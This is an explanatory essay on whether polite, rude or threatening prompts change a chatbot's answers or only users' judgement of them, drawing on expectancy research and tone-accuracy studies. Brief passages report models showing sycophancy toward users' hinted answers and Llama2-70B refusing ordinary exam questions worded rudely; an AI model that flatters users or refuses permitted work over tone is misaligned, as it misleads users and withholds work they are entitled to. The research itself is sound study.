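# Do users' interaction styles change the quality of AI output, or only their perception of it?

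## How can a change in the output be told from a change in how it is seen?

Many users of AI chatbots say please and thank you and believe that courtesy gets them better work. Others write curt orders, or swear at the model when it makes a mistake, and believe that this improves the work. Researchers have looked into both beliefs, some by changing the wording of requests and scoring the replies, others by studying what users think of the replies they get.

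Suppose two colleagues use the same chatbot to draft reports. One types "summary, 300 words, no fluff" and tells the model it is useless when a draft disappoints. The other says please and thanks it for the last summary. Each tries the other's style for an afternoon, thinks the drafts are worse, and goes back. Both could find support for their preference. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) quotes prompting advice to drop "please" and get straight to the point. But an interviewee in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* argues that "please" marks what follows as a request, and that polite wording may steer the model towards the more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of the internet. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* mentions a writer, Becca Caddy, who removed the polite words from her prompts and said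 the replies got worse. However, she and the two colleagues all knew which style they were using, so the replies may have been worse, or they may have been just as good and seemed worse because the reader expected less.

Outright rudeness seems to be uncommon. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used software to classify 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5% blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. In the surveys that TechRadar cites, however, 67% of Americans say they are nice to AI, and nearly 70% of chatbot users admit to having sworn at one. The Claude figures are easy to reconcile with the swearing, since someone who swears in one chat out of a hundred still counts as having sworn. They are harder to reconcile with the reported politeness, even allowing for different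 populations, which suggests that people's accounts of their own manner are a poor substitute for the messages they wrote.

*Interaction style* means how a user addresses a model, including tone, emotional appeals, pushback (messages that doubt or reject an answer), and how the user reveals information over the conversation. *Tone* is the politeness, rudeness or threat in the wording of a message whose task stays the same. *Hostile prompting* means insulting, threatening or confronting a model while asking it to do ordinary work. *Output quality* is how good a reply is by a standard independent of the user's opinion, such as a known right answer or the rating of a *blinded* judge, who does not know which style produced the reply. *Perceived quality* is how good the user judges the reply to be. The two colleagues make a claim about output quality, but all their evidence is about perceived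 quality.

### What tone is to a language model

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, computing what is likely to come next from all the text so far. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, write this as a function, *m* = LLM(*u*, *H*; *θ*). The reply *m* depends on the user's latest message *u*, the history *H* of every earlier message and reply, and the model's parameters *θ*, which are fixed after training. The model receives an insult only as words in the user's message, and those words stay in the history for later turns.

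Whether those few words matter depends on training. Models learn from human writing, in which rude and polite questions draw different answers, and then from people's feedback on model replies. *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) points out that this feedback can embed human preferences and biases in the system. A reply could therefore plausibly change with the tone of the request, even if the model has no feelings. But the change need not make the work better or worse. For example, a model could apologise to an angry user and then give the same answer it would have given anyway.

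Output can also change by chance. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely next words, a step called sampling, so the same prompt gets different answers on different occasions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) put 570 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in several tones, running the full set ten times in each tone. With very polite wording, the share of right answers ranged from 87.72% to 89.82% across the ten runs, a difference of twelve questions with identical prompts. The ten-run averages for very polite and fawning wording differed by less than one question. Someone who tries each tone only once or twice will mostly see this random variation.

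### Three routes from style to rating

Apart from chance, a user's style can reach the user's rating by three routes.

On the **output route**, the user's style changes the reply itself, so a reader who didn't know how the request was worded could still see the difference.

On the **rating route**, the reply stays the same, but a belief about it changes the rating it gets. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) told some participants that the poems they were reading came from named poets and told others that an AI had produced them. The first group rated the poems' quality 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants who were told nothing about the source guessed it correctly for 47.3% of the poems, slightly below chance, and rated the AI-written poems higher, at 5.30 against 4.18. The experiment tested beliefs about who wrote the text. A user's belief that rudeness makes a model "try harder"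 may affect ratings less, or more.

In the **feedback route**, a belief changes what the user writes next, and the new messages change the output. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a study in which researchers from MIT and Arizona State University gave 310 people a mental-health chatbot. They told each person either that it cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a bot that ran on the language model GPT-3 and half used ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The description did not change how either bot worked. People who were told that the bot cared rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly, its replies became more positive in turn, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. After a few turns, the groups were therefore no longer rating the same output. This is not evidence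 that expectations improve the output, because a positive reply is not necessarily a good one.

The feedback route complicates any simple contrast between "real" and "imagined" effects, because the user's belief leads to a change in the text that a blinded judge would detect. Suppose the courteous colleague expects courtesy to help and so explains the task more patiently in the second message. The draft improves because of the explanation, but the colleague credits the "please".

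### Splitting the gap

The feedback route needs at least two turns, so it drops out if one looks at a single request and a single reply. That leaves the output and the rating, and a little notation separates them. Let R(*b*,*o*) be the average rating when the rater believes that the user wrote in style *b*, and style *o* is the one that actually produced the output. With two styles there are four combinations. The figures here are invented, on a ten-point scale:

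| | Output from a polite message | Output from a hostile message |
|---|---|---|
| Rater believes the message was polite | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Rater believes the message was hostile | 6.5 | 6.2 |

In ordinary life people meet only two of these cells, the ones where belief and fact agree. They compare 7.4 with 6.2 and conclude that politeness is worth 1.2 points. To divide the 1.2 one has to change one thing at a time, which means passing through a cell where belief and fact disagree. Changing the output first gives:

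R(polite,polite) − R(hostile,hostile) = [R(polite,polite) − R(polite,hostile)] + [R(polite,hostile) − R(hostile,hostile)]

1.2 = 0.4 + 0.8

The 0.4 is what the better output is worth while the belief stays fixed at "polite". The 0.8 is what the belief is worth while the output stays fixed. One could just as well change the belief first:

R(polite,polite) − R(hostile,hostile) = [R(polite,polite) − R(hostile,polite)] + [R(hostile,polite) − R(hostile,hostile)]

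1.2 = 0.9 + 0.3

Now perception accounts for 0.9 and output for 0.3. Both calculations are correct. The improvement in the output raises ratings by 0.4 among raters who think the user was polite, but by only 0.3 among those who think the user was hostile, perhaps because people who expect a poor reply read it less closely and miss some of its strengths. The 0.1 difference (7.4 − 7.0 − 6.5 + 6.2) is an interaction, which appears only when the output and the raters' belief about the user both change. The order of the steps determines whether it is counted under output or perception. Splitting it evenly gives 0.35 for output and 0.85 for perception, but that split is a convention, and it seems better to publish all four averages.

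With real data, the order of the changes can matter much more. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a target picture with either an older or a newer version of the image generator DALL-E, then reran the prompts written for each version on the other. Users of the newer version came closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity measure. If the model is upgraded first, the upgrade adds 0.0084 and the users' better prompts add 0.0079. If the prompts are changed first, they add only 0.0020, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the model upgrade accounts for nearly all of the gain. The prompts written for the newer version were longer and fuller, and the older version could make little use of the extra detail.

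Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested all four combinations of author and label on a related question. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled them as human or AI-generated regardless of who had written them. A further group of readers got no information about the author. On a five-point scale, the human texts averaged 3.64 under the human label and 3.52 under the AI label, while GPT-4's texts averaged 4.13 and 3.91. A study using only honest labels would have compared 3.64 with 3.91 and reported that the AI's advice was 0.27 better. The four averages split that gap into a gain of 0.49 from the AI's text and a loss of 0.22 from its label, or 0.39 and 0.12 if the label is changed first. The label differences did not meet the researchers' own threshold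 for statistical significance, so they may be chance. But if text and label do have opposite effects, a comparison with honest labels shows only the difference between them, and a gap near zero could hide two large effects.

### An experiment for all four cells

For tone, the difficult conditions to create are those in which a user believes the message was polite but reads the reply to a hostile one, or the reverse. Placebo researchers face the same difficulty with drugs and solve it with the balanced placebo design, which varies what participants are told independently of what they receive. Some take the drug but are told it is a placebo, and others take the placebo but are told it is the drug. *Illustrating caffeine's pharmacological and expectancy effects utilizing a balanced placebo design* (1996) used this method to study caffeine in 100 male undergraduates.

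The equivalent for a chatbot is software that rewrites users' messages before they reach the model, without the users knowing. Every participant gets the same task and the same facts. One coin toss decides whether the participant must write politely or with hostility, and a second decides which tone reaches the model. The message keeps its tone if the two tosses match. Otherwise, the software rewrites it in the other tone. The participant sees only the original message and the reply, and rates the reply. A judge who sees the task and the reply, but neither version of the message, also rates the reply.

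The participants' ratings fill the table, and the judge's ratings measure the difference in output, unaffected by beliefs about tone. Both are needed. For example, if participants who all believe they were polite rate the replies to polite messages 0.4 higher, but blinded judges rate all the replies equally, then the polite wording probably made the replies more agreeable without improving the work.

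Random assignment matters because users often become frustrated when an assistant errs, as Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) note in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. In ordinary chat logs, hostile messages will therefore cluster around hard tasks and bad answers, and hostility would look harmful even if it had no effect. Random assignment breaks that link, but if exclusions then remove people from one group at a higher rate than another, the groups may differ in more than the treatment. Bernays and colleagues excluded 64 of their 200 participants for not following the task instructions. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of 931 because they could not correctly recall what they had heard about authorship, which left groups of 218, 268 and 155. Random assignment alone would have made these groups roughly equal.

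The main practical difficulty is rewriting messages so that the tone changes but the task doesn't. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 400 spoken test questions to sound frustrated, and instructed it to keep every number, option and constraint. Even so, 47 failed their audit because they had lost task information, such as an answer option, and three experts then reviewed the rest. Subtler losses are possible too. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) rewrote customers' chatbot messages to resemble the more formal ones that people send to human agents, then had a model classify what each customer wanted. Accuracy fell by 1.9% relative to the original messages. If only the messages in the mismatched cells were rewritten, that sort of damage would look like an effect of tone. The remedy is to paraphrase the messages in the matched cells too, keeping their tone, so that rewriting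 affects all four cells equally.

The rewriter may refuse some messages. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked several models to polish people's comments before they were sent. The polishing removed much of the hostility and left the topic nearly intact, as the experiment requires. But Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, almost all of them at the hostile end. If the experimenters dropped such cases, the cell for hostile users with polite output would lose its angriest people, which would probably be enough to raise its average rating, so a person would have to rewrite those messages by hand.

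The reply can also reveal which tone the model received. A model that has just received an insult may open with an apology, which will puzzle a participant who wrote "could you please". Judges can infer the tone from the apology too. The experimenters should therefore ask everyone, at the end, which tone they think the model received, and check whether the guesses beat chance. Blinding is easy to spoil. The four raters whom Bernays and colleagues hired did not know the hypotheses or the assigned conditions, but they had to read the emotional messages to check whether each participant had expressed the required emotion.

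One reply per message is not enough, because sampling makes replies vary. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images for every prompt and averaged the scores. Here the software could generate ten replies to each message, show the participant one at random, and send all ten to the judges. The number of participants needed depends on the desired statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

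Two changes would make the same experiment more informative. The first is to show a message and its reply to outside readers who have written nothing themselves. This would help to separate the effect of a user's belief from that of mood, since someone who has just spent ten minutes insulting a machine may also be in a bad mood. The second is to extend the conversation, with every message passing through the rewriter, which would make it possible to test the feedback route. If the model received hostile wording throughout a set of conversations, and blinded judges prefer the final drafts of the users who thought they were being polite, tone cannot be the reason, since it was the same for everyone. Those users must have given the model something else, such as more detail or clearer corrections.

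None of this works if participants know about the rewriting, so they cannot give fully informed consent in advance. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* makes the same point about drug studies, where two of the four groups are told something false. Chatbot researchers already have ways of handling this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed incentives, had ethics board approval for what it treated as authorised deception, kept its scenarios away from extreme harms, and told participants everything at the end. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) obtained consent to the conversations while withholding the chatbot's strategies, disclosed them in stages afterwards, and let people withdraw their data. An ethics board would also want to know how the hostile condition affects the way participants treat other people. In the study by Bernays and colleagues,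 participants finished a session with ChatGPT and then answered an e-mail from an imaginary subordinate who had made a mistake. On a five-point scale, raters scored the hostility of these answers at 2.08 for participants who had blamed the model and 1.21 for those who had praised it.

### How much of this exists

No published study appears to have filled all four cells for tone, though most of the parts exist separately.

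Ordinary prompting studies have no rater. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a typical example, wrote each multiple-choice question in versions ranging from very polite to very rude, then used a program to extract the model's answers and check them against the key. This is a sound measure of output quality as far as right answers go, but it leaves every cell of R(*b*,*o*) empty because there was no rater to hold a belief.

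Studies of belief have the opposite gap. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, though the difficulty never changed. Designs like this vary *b* and hold the system constant, so they can fill only one column of the table. *Evaluating Interactive AI* (Villa, Welsch and Denisova, 2024) announces a workshop on the wider problem that expectations of new technology undermine user studies without placebo controls.

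Bernays and colleagues randomly assigned live users to express praise, anger or blame, or to stay neutral, while asking GPT-4o to improve a public statement. Raters scored the improvement at 3.70 after praise and 2.84 after neutral requests. But the participants wrote their own follow-up messages, so being assigned to praise the model may have changed the content of their messages as well as the tone. The paper reports no ratings by the users themselves, so it doesn't show whether tone changed their perception of the output.

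Silent rewriting has also been tried before. In a third group in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 revised participants' prompts without their knowledge before the prompts reached the image generator. The revisions removed 58% of the benefit of the newer generator, often by adding details that nobody had asked for. The method can evidently be used with live users, but the rewriting concerned content, and software scored the images. Sarkar and colleagues also rewrote prompts for content, using old chat logs in which users had shown dissatisfaction. Their judges compared the new reply with the original while looking at both versions of the prompt. They say that a live test would be ideal but was beyond the scope of their work.

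Alavi and colleagues came closest to the full design. They took 15,961 real prompts, had GPT-4-Turbo make the polite ones plain and the plain ones polite, kept the two versions within five tokens (words or parts of words) of each other in length, and sent both to the same model. Then 401 outside raters read prompts together with their replies, and gave the polite pairs an average of 5.26 and the non-polite pairs 5.37. "Non-polite" mostly meant bare commands, so the contrast is milder than polite against hostile. Because raters saw each reply with the prompt that produced it, the similar averages could mean that politeness changed neither the replies nor how raters saw them, or that it changed both in ways that cancelled out. The study could have completed the design with the same prompts and replies by showing some raters each reply under the other version of its prompt.

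## What has psychology found about people seeing the effects they expect?

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how the expectations of the person running a test affect its result. In *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2007) distinguishes two possible effects of a teacher overrating a pupil. The teacher may mark that pupil's work more generously than identical work from a pupil he underrates, even though the favoured pupil has learned nothing extra. Jussim calls this *bias*. The teacher may also treat the pupil differently, so that the pupil learns more and the false belief comes true. This is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Psychologists call both expectancy effects, and the teacher can't tell from his marks alone which one has occurred.

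### The horse that watched its questioners

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a commission of 13 experts, who found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Another psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, then examined the performance in detail.

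Pfungst first sent von Osten away. Hans still answered other people correctly (Amusing Planet, *Clever Hans*, 2020), so secret signals from the owner could not be the whole explanation. Pfungst then made sure that the questioner did not know the answer. In one test, described in his *Clever Hans* (1907), von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Each man knew only his own number, and Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the same sums knowing both numbers, Hans got 29 right.

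Hans evidently needed a questioner who knew the answer. He also needed to see the questioner, since he did badly when blinders blocked his view. Pfungst therefore watched the questioners and found that they were making small movements without knowing it. After asking, they bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they had in mind, they relaxed and their heads came up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose.

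Spectators counted the taps of Hans the horse correctly, and a stranger in the next room who hadn't heard the question would have reached the same correct answer. Hans's answers really did depend on who asked and what that person knew, but the spectators were mistaken about the cause. Pfungst had to blind the questioner to expose this mistake, because blinding the person who counted the taps would not have revealed it.

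### Bright rats and promising pupils

Robert Rosenthal developed an experimental method to study what had happened by accident with Clever Hans. He gave people false expectations at random and checked whether they came true. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an early example, which Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963. Twelve psychology students each received five laboratory rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. The experimenters told six students that their rats had been bred to run mazes well, and the other six that theirs had been bred to run them poorly.

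The "bright" rats did better from the start, while some of the "dull" ones would not even leave the starting position. Afterwards, the students with "bright" rats rated their animals as more pleasant and likeable, and said they had handled them more often and more gently. This handling may have improved the rats' performance, since a rat used to gentle hands is probably calmer in a maze. However, the students ran the sessions and knew the labels, so generous scoring may account for part of the gap, though it would not easily explain why some rats refused to move.

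Rosenthal's best-known study, conducted in a school, used the same idea. In May 1964 the teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco, which the researchers called Oak School, gave their pupils a test labelled "Test of Inflected Acquisition". It was an ordinary intelligence test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise, and they believed it predicted which children were about to bloom intellectually. In September, at the end of a staff meeting, the researchers casually mentioned the names of the likely "spurters", about five in each class. They had picked the names using a table of random numbers. They did nothing else for these children, and retested the whole school during the year and at the end of it.

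Rosenthal and Jacobson report in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* that the 65 named children gained 12.22 IQ points on average by the end of the year, while the 255 others gained 8.42. The difference was much larger in the first two grades than in later ones. In the first grade the named children gained 27.4 points and their classmates 12.0, and in the second grade they gained 16.5 and their classmates 7.0. From the third grade to the sixth, the difference ranged from 3.4 points in favour of the named children to 0.7 against them. The large gains in the first two grades came from only 19 named children, seven in the first grade and twelve in the second.

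Some of the individual scores are also hard to believe. Jussim lists five "bloomers" whose scores went from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. The average on such tests is about 100, and a score of 17 from a child in an ordinary classroom probably means the child did not follow the instructions. Without these five, the difference between the named children and the rest disappears.

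When Rosenthal repeated the study with Judy Evans in two Midwestern schools with mostly middle-class pupils, the results were different. According to preliminary results that Rosenthal and Jacobson report in a footnote, the named children had no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, named boys gained more than other boys (over 16 points against fewer than 9), but named girls gained less than other girls (just over 5 against about 15). At Oak School, it was the girls who had benefited in reasoning. The researchers had no ready explanation for the reversal. Chance seems a plausible one, since the results could be split in so many ways by sex, grade and type of test, although the researchers calculated very long odds against it.

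At the end of the year, the teachers described the named children as happier, more curious and more interesting than the others. Many of the other children had gained IQ points too, but the more they gained, the less favourably their teachers rated them. A teacher's impression of a pupil could therefore move in the opposite direction from the pupil's test score. Rosenthal and Jacobson allowed for this when they concluded that the named children had become livelier intellectually, or at least that their teachers saw them that way.

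Later work found a smaller effect than the one that made Oak School famous. Only about a third of the attempts to demonstrate a self-fulfilling prophecy succeeded, which critics took as a failure. Defenders replied that only about 5% would have succeeded if there were no effect. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin pooled the first 345 studies of expectations between people, and by Jussim's account the average effect was equal to a correlation of about .30. Many of these experiments had deliberately misled someone, whereas teachers' ordinary sources of information seldom mislead them. When researchers instead measured the expectations that teachers had formed themselves, and controlled for pupils' earlier achievement and motivation, the effect was typically .1 to .2.

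Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that teachers' expectations do become self-fulfilling in classrooms, but that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up. The effects may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. It remained unclear whether expectations change intelligence at all, though the two sides of that dispute give similar estimates. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* points out that critics put the effect on IQ at zero, while advocates put it at a correlation that is often zero and never consistently much above .2.

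The classroom studies can also separate biased marking from self-fulfilling prophecy, because teachers award grades but do not mark standardised tests. If teachers' expectations only changed what pupils learned, they should predict grades and test scores about equally well. They predict grades better, even after researchers allow for earlier grades, and Jussim attributes the difference to biased marking. In his summary, self-fulfilling prophecies account for a quarter to a third of the link between expectations and later achievement, and accurate judgement accounts for the rest. For grades, prophecy and bias together account for about half of the link. A false expectation therefore tends to appear to have a larger effect when the person who holds it also does the scoring.

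Experiments also produce stronger self-fulfilling prophecies when researchers mislead teachers early in the school year, since teachers are harder to fool about pupils they already know.

### A real change and a timing error in one experiment

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who had just unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly down the corridor. The words had supposedly *primed* the idea of old age, and with it slowness, without the students noticing. The assistant who timed them with a stopwatch did not know which students had seen the words, but the experimenter who gave them the sentences may have known.

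Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, first repeated the study without that weakness, using 120 students. They didn't tell the experimenters who had received which sentences, and they timed the students with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor. Students primed with words about old age took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

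Then they deliberately put the weakness back. They recruited ten experimenters and spent an hour persuading five of them that primed participants would walk more slowly, and the other five that they would walk faster. The first "participant" whom each experimenter met was an actor who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters could see who had been primed. The researchers also told them that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to time each participant by hand as well. Fifty new students took part, and these were their average times in seconds:

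| | Stopwatch, primed | Stopwatch, not primed | Sensors, primed | Sensors, not primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter expected slower walking | 7.25 | 6.73 | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Experimenter expected faster walking | 5.80 | 6.43 | 6.07 | 6.01 |

Experimenters who expected primed students to walk more slowly measured a slowdown of 0.52 seconds with their stopwatches, and the sensors confirmed most of it, recording a slowdown of 0.43 seconds. Experimenters who expected primed students to walk faster measured a gain of 0.63 seconds. According to the sensors, however, these students walked no faster than the others, so the entire gain came from how the experimenters had used their stopwatches.

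The experiment therefore produced both a real change in behaviour and a measurement error, and the experimenters timing the walks could not tell which of the two they had caused. It is less clear how the first group slowed their participants down. Doyen and colleagues think it likely that experimenters who expected slowness behaved differently and that the students picked this up, but they did not record the experimenters' manner. Expectation alone can't have been enough, or the second group's participants would have walked faster. The researchers suggest that the experimenter's behaviour had to match what the words implied. With five experimenters in each group, some of the difference may also come from differences between the individual experimenters.

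### Participants who want the study to work

Study participants form expectations, just as the people running the study do, and Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that participants act on theirs. Orne was studying hypnosis and wanted a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotised would refuse to do it. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each of which required 224 additions, took away their watches, and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a second version, he gave participants instructions on a card to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They kept doing this for hours too. When asked about it later, they said it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

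Orne also compared how people responded to a request to do five push-ups. Some acquaintances who were asked to do them as a favour wanted to know why. Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically asked where to do them.

These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, as Orne acknowledged, and they show only that participants obey instructions. His larger claim was that participants also follow unspoken instructions. He argued that most volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for signs of what it is about and tend to behave in the way that would confirm the hypothesis, largely without being aware of it. Orne called the sum of these signs the *demand characteristics* of the experiment. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory itself and above all the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after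 a treatment can guess that the treatment is supposed to change the score.

Better evidence for the larger claim came from an experiment on sensory deprivation. Earlier studies had reported that people became disturbed or confused when researchers shut out light and sound. Orne suspected that those studies' precautions were partly responsible, so he kept the precautions and left out the deprivation. His participants signed an alarming release form, then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and a red panic button. Ten others, who were told they were controls, spent four hours in the same room without the button. On 13 of 14 measures, the group with the panic button differed from the controls in the direction that sensory deprivation was supposed to produce. Only six of the differences were individually significant, even by a lenient test, but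 together they were very unlikely to be due to chance.

Demand characteristics may have real effects on participants, as well as prompting them to play along. Four hours beside a panic button may make a person anxious, and that anxiety may make them do worse on a test. Orne thought that hints were most powerful when they conveyed the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who saw exactly what the experimenter wanted sometimes tried so hard to be honest that they biased their answers against the hypothesis.

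More recent experiments have measured how much people change their responses when told what the researchers hope to find. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth did this in 2018 with eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that the researchers expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. On average, the two groups differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people's scores vary). Asking participants directly to do the researchers a favour changed their responses several times as much.

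Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even less in 2019. They repeated five political science survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. This did not change the results, and even offering money for answers that fit the hypothesis did not change them consistently. Nicholas Coles and colleagues pooled many studies in a meta-analysis and found that demand characteristics had a small effect on average, but that the effect varied greatly between studies.

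These results conflict with Orne's less than they first appear to. His participants sat in a laboratory for hours under the eye of a researcher, whereas people who answer a survey online may never meet one. Survey participants would also find it harder to help the researcher. In most survey experiments each person sees only one version of a question, so to produce the desired difference they would have to guess how people who saw the other version were answering. Someone who tries both versions and knows which is meant to be better doesn't have to guess.

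### Judges who know which treatment they are judging

Medicine has the best measurements of how knowing which treatment a patient received affects an assessor's judgement. In some clinical trials, two assessors rate the same patients on the same outcome, and only one of them knows who received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, gathered 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most depended a good deal on the assessor's opinion.

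The review compared *odds ratios*, which here means the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among controls. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which the researchers describe as a 36% exaggeration. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors of the same patients would typically find 0.51, which looks like a strong one. The average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), and individual trials varied widely. In six of the 21 trials, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

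Surprisingly little disagreement between assessors produced this bias. In the trials with the necessary data, the two assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones among the controls and 35% fewer among the treated patients, so they were lenient with both groups but more lenient where they hoped for success. Equal leniency would have distorted the comparison between the groups far less.

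Assessors who give a score have even more room to see what they expect. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, looked at 16 trials that used rating scales, such as scales of illness severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 230%. The widest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers, where the blinded investigators judged photographs while the treating investigator looked at the patients' faces, which may show things that a photograph doesn't. All 21 trials in the earlier review had similar complications, but the researchers found no clear sign that these explained the result.

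The bias should be smaller when the outcome leaves less to opinion, and the earlier review offers some support for this. The unblinded odds ratio was 0.55 times the blinded one for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 times for moderately subjective ones. But few trials had moderately subjective outcomes, and the formal test found no significant relationship between subjectivity and bias. Neither review included an outcome like death, where an assessor's hopes can make little difference to what is recorded.

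A user who tries a new tone on a chatbot and then judges whether the work has improved is much like the unblinded assessor, and the standards for judging drafts and summaries are at least as loose as those for judging a healing wound. The user may also give the model cues, as Hans's questioner did for the horse. A message can reveal which answer the user wants, and language models often go along with such hints, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. A blinded judge of the replies would correct for the user's hopes but would not detect the hints, just as a stranger counting Hans's hoofbeats would not have detected the questioner's cues.

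## Do polite, rude or threatening prompts change how many answers are right?

When a program marks multiple-choice answers, a person's expectations can't affect the marking, so any difference in score between tones must come from the replies. Several groups have run such tests since 2024. In one test, insults cut a model's score almost in half, while in another, which received press coverage, they raised the score. Many of the other differences are only a point or two.

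### A large loss under the worst insult

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote the same request at eight levels of politeness and had native speakers rank the versions to check the order. They then put 5,700 English questions to three models. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the percentages of right answers at four of the eight levels:

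| | Most polite | Level 4 of 8 | Second rudest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama2-70B | 55.1 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 28.4 |

The rudest wording brought the score of Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the drop in its score came at the last step of the scale, from a brusque command to outright abuse. GPT-4 did best in the middle of the scale and slightly better under abuse than under extreme courtesy. On Japanese questions, GPT-3.5 scored highest at the second-rudest level (52.0%) and lowest at the rudest (44.8%). Only Llama2-70B's scores came close to rising steadily with politeness, as all of these scores should have if each increase in courtesy helped.

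Refusals probably explain much of Llama2-70B's sharp drop in score. In a separate test of social bias, Yin and colleagues noticed that the model tended to refuse the rudest requests, and a refused exam question usually earns no mark. They also gave the exam to the base model, which is Llama2-70B before Meta trained it to behave as an assistant, and its score fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%. Evidently, an insult doesn't stop the network from finding the answer, and the later training made the model so sensitive to rudeness. A refusal is still a bad result for users, but they can see it at once and ask again, whereas they may not notice a wrong answer.

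The scoring rule may also have favoured polite prompts. Yin and colleagues counted a reply as right if the correct letter appeared anywhere in it, so a reply that discussed all four options would count as right whatever it concluded. When they asked the same models for summaries, politer requests tended to produce longer ones. If politer prompts also produced longer exam replies, some of their advantage could come from the extra text.

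### The fifty questions that made rudeness famous

In October 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University reported the opposite result in the first version of *Mind Your Tone*. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history and supply the answers. Each question had five versions, which differed only in their opening words. A very polite version might begin with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening. In every prompt, they instructed the model to respond with only the letter of the answer and not to explain.

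Dobariya and Kumar ran the full set on GPT-4o ten times in each tone. Accuracy rose with each step towards rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. Eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly by their test.

Fortune covered the result that month in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, and Live Science published *Being mean to ChatGPT increases its accuracy*. United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* promised to explain why a little rudeness "might just make it smarter". The researchers had been more careful. They called the experiments preliminary, named the small set of questions as a limitation, and suggested that more advanced models might disregard tone. They also advised against hostile interfaces, a warning that Fortune and Live Science both included in their headlines.

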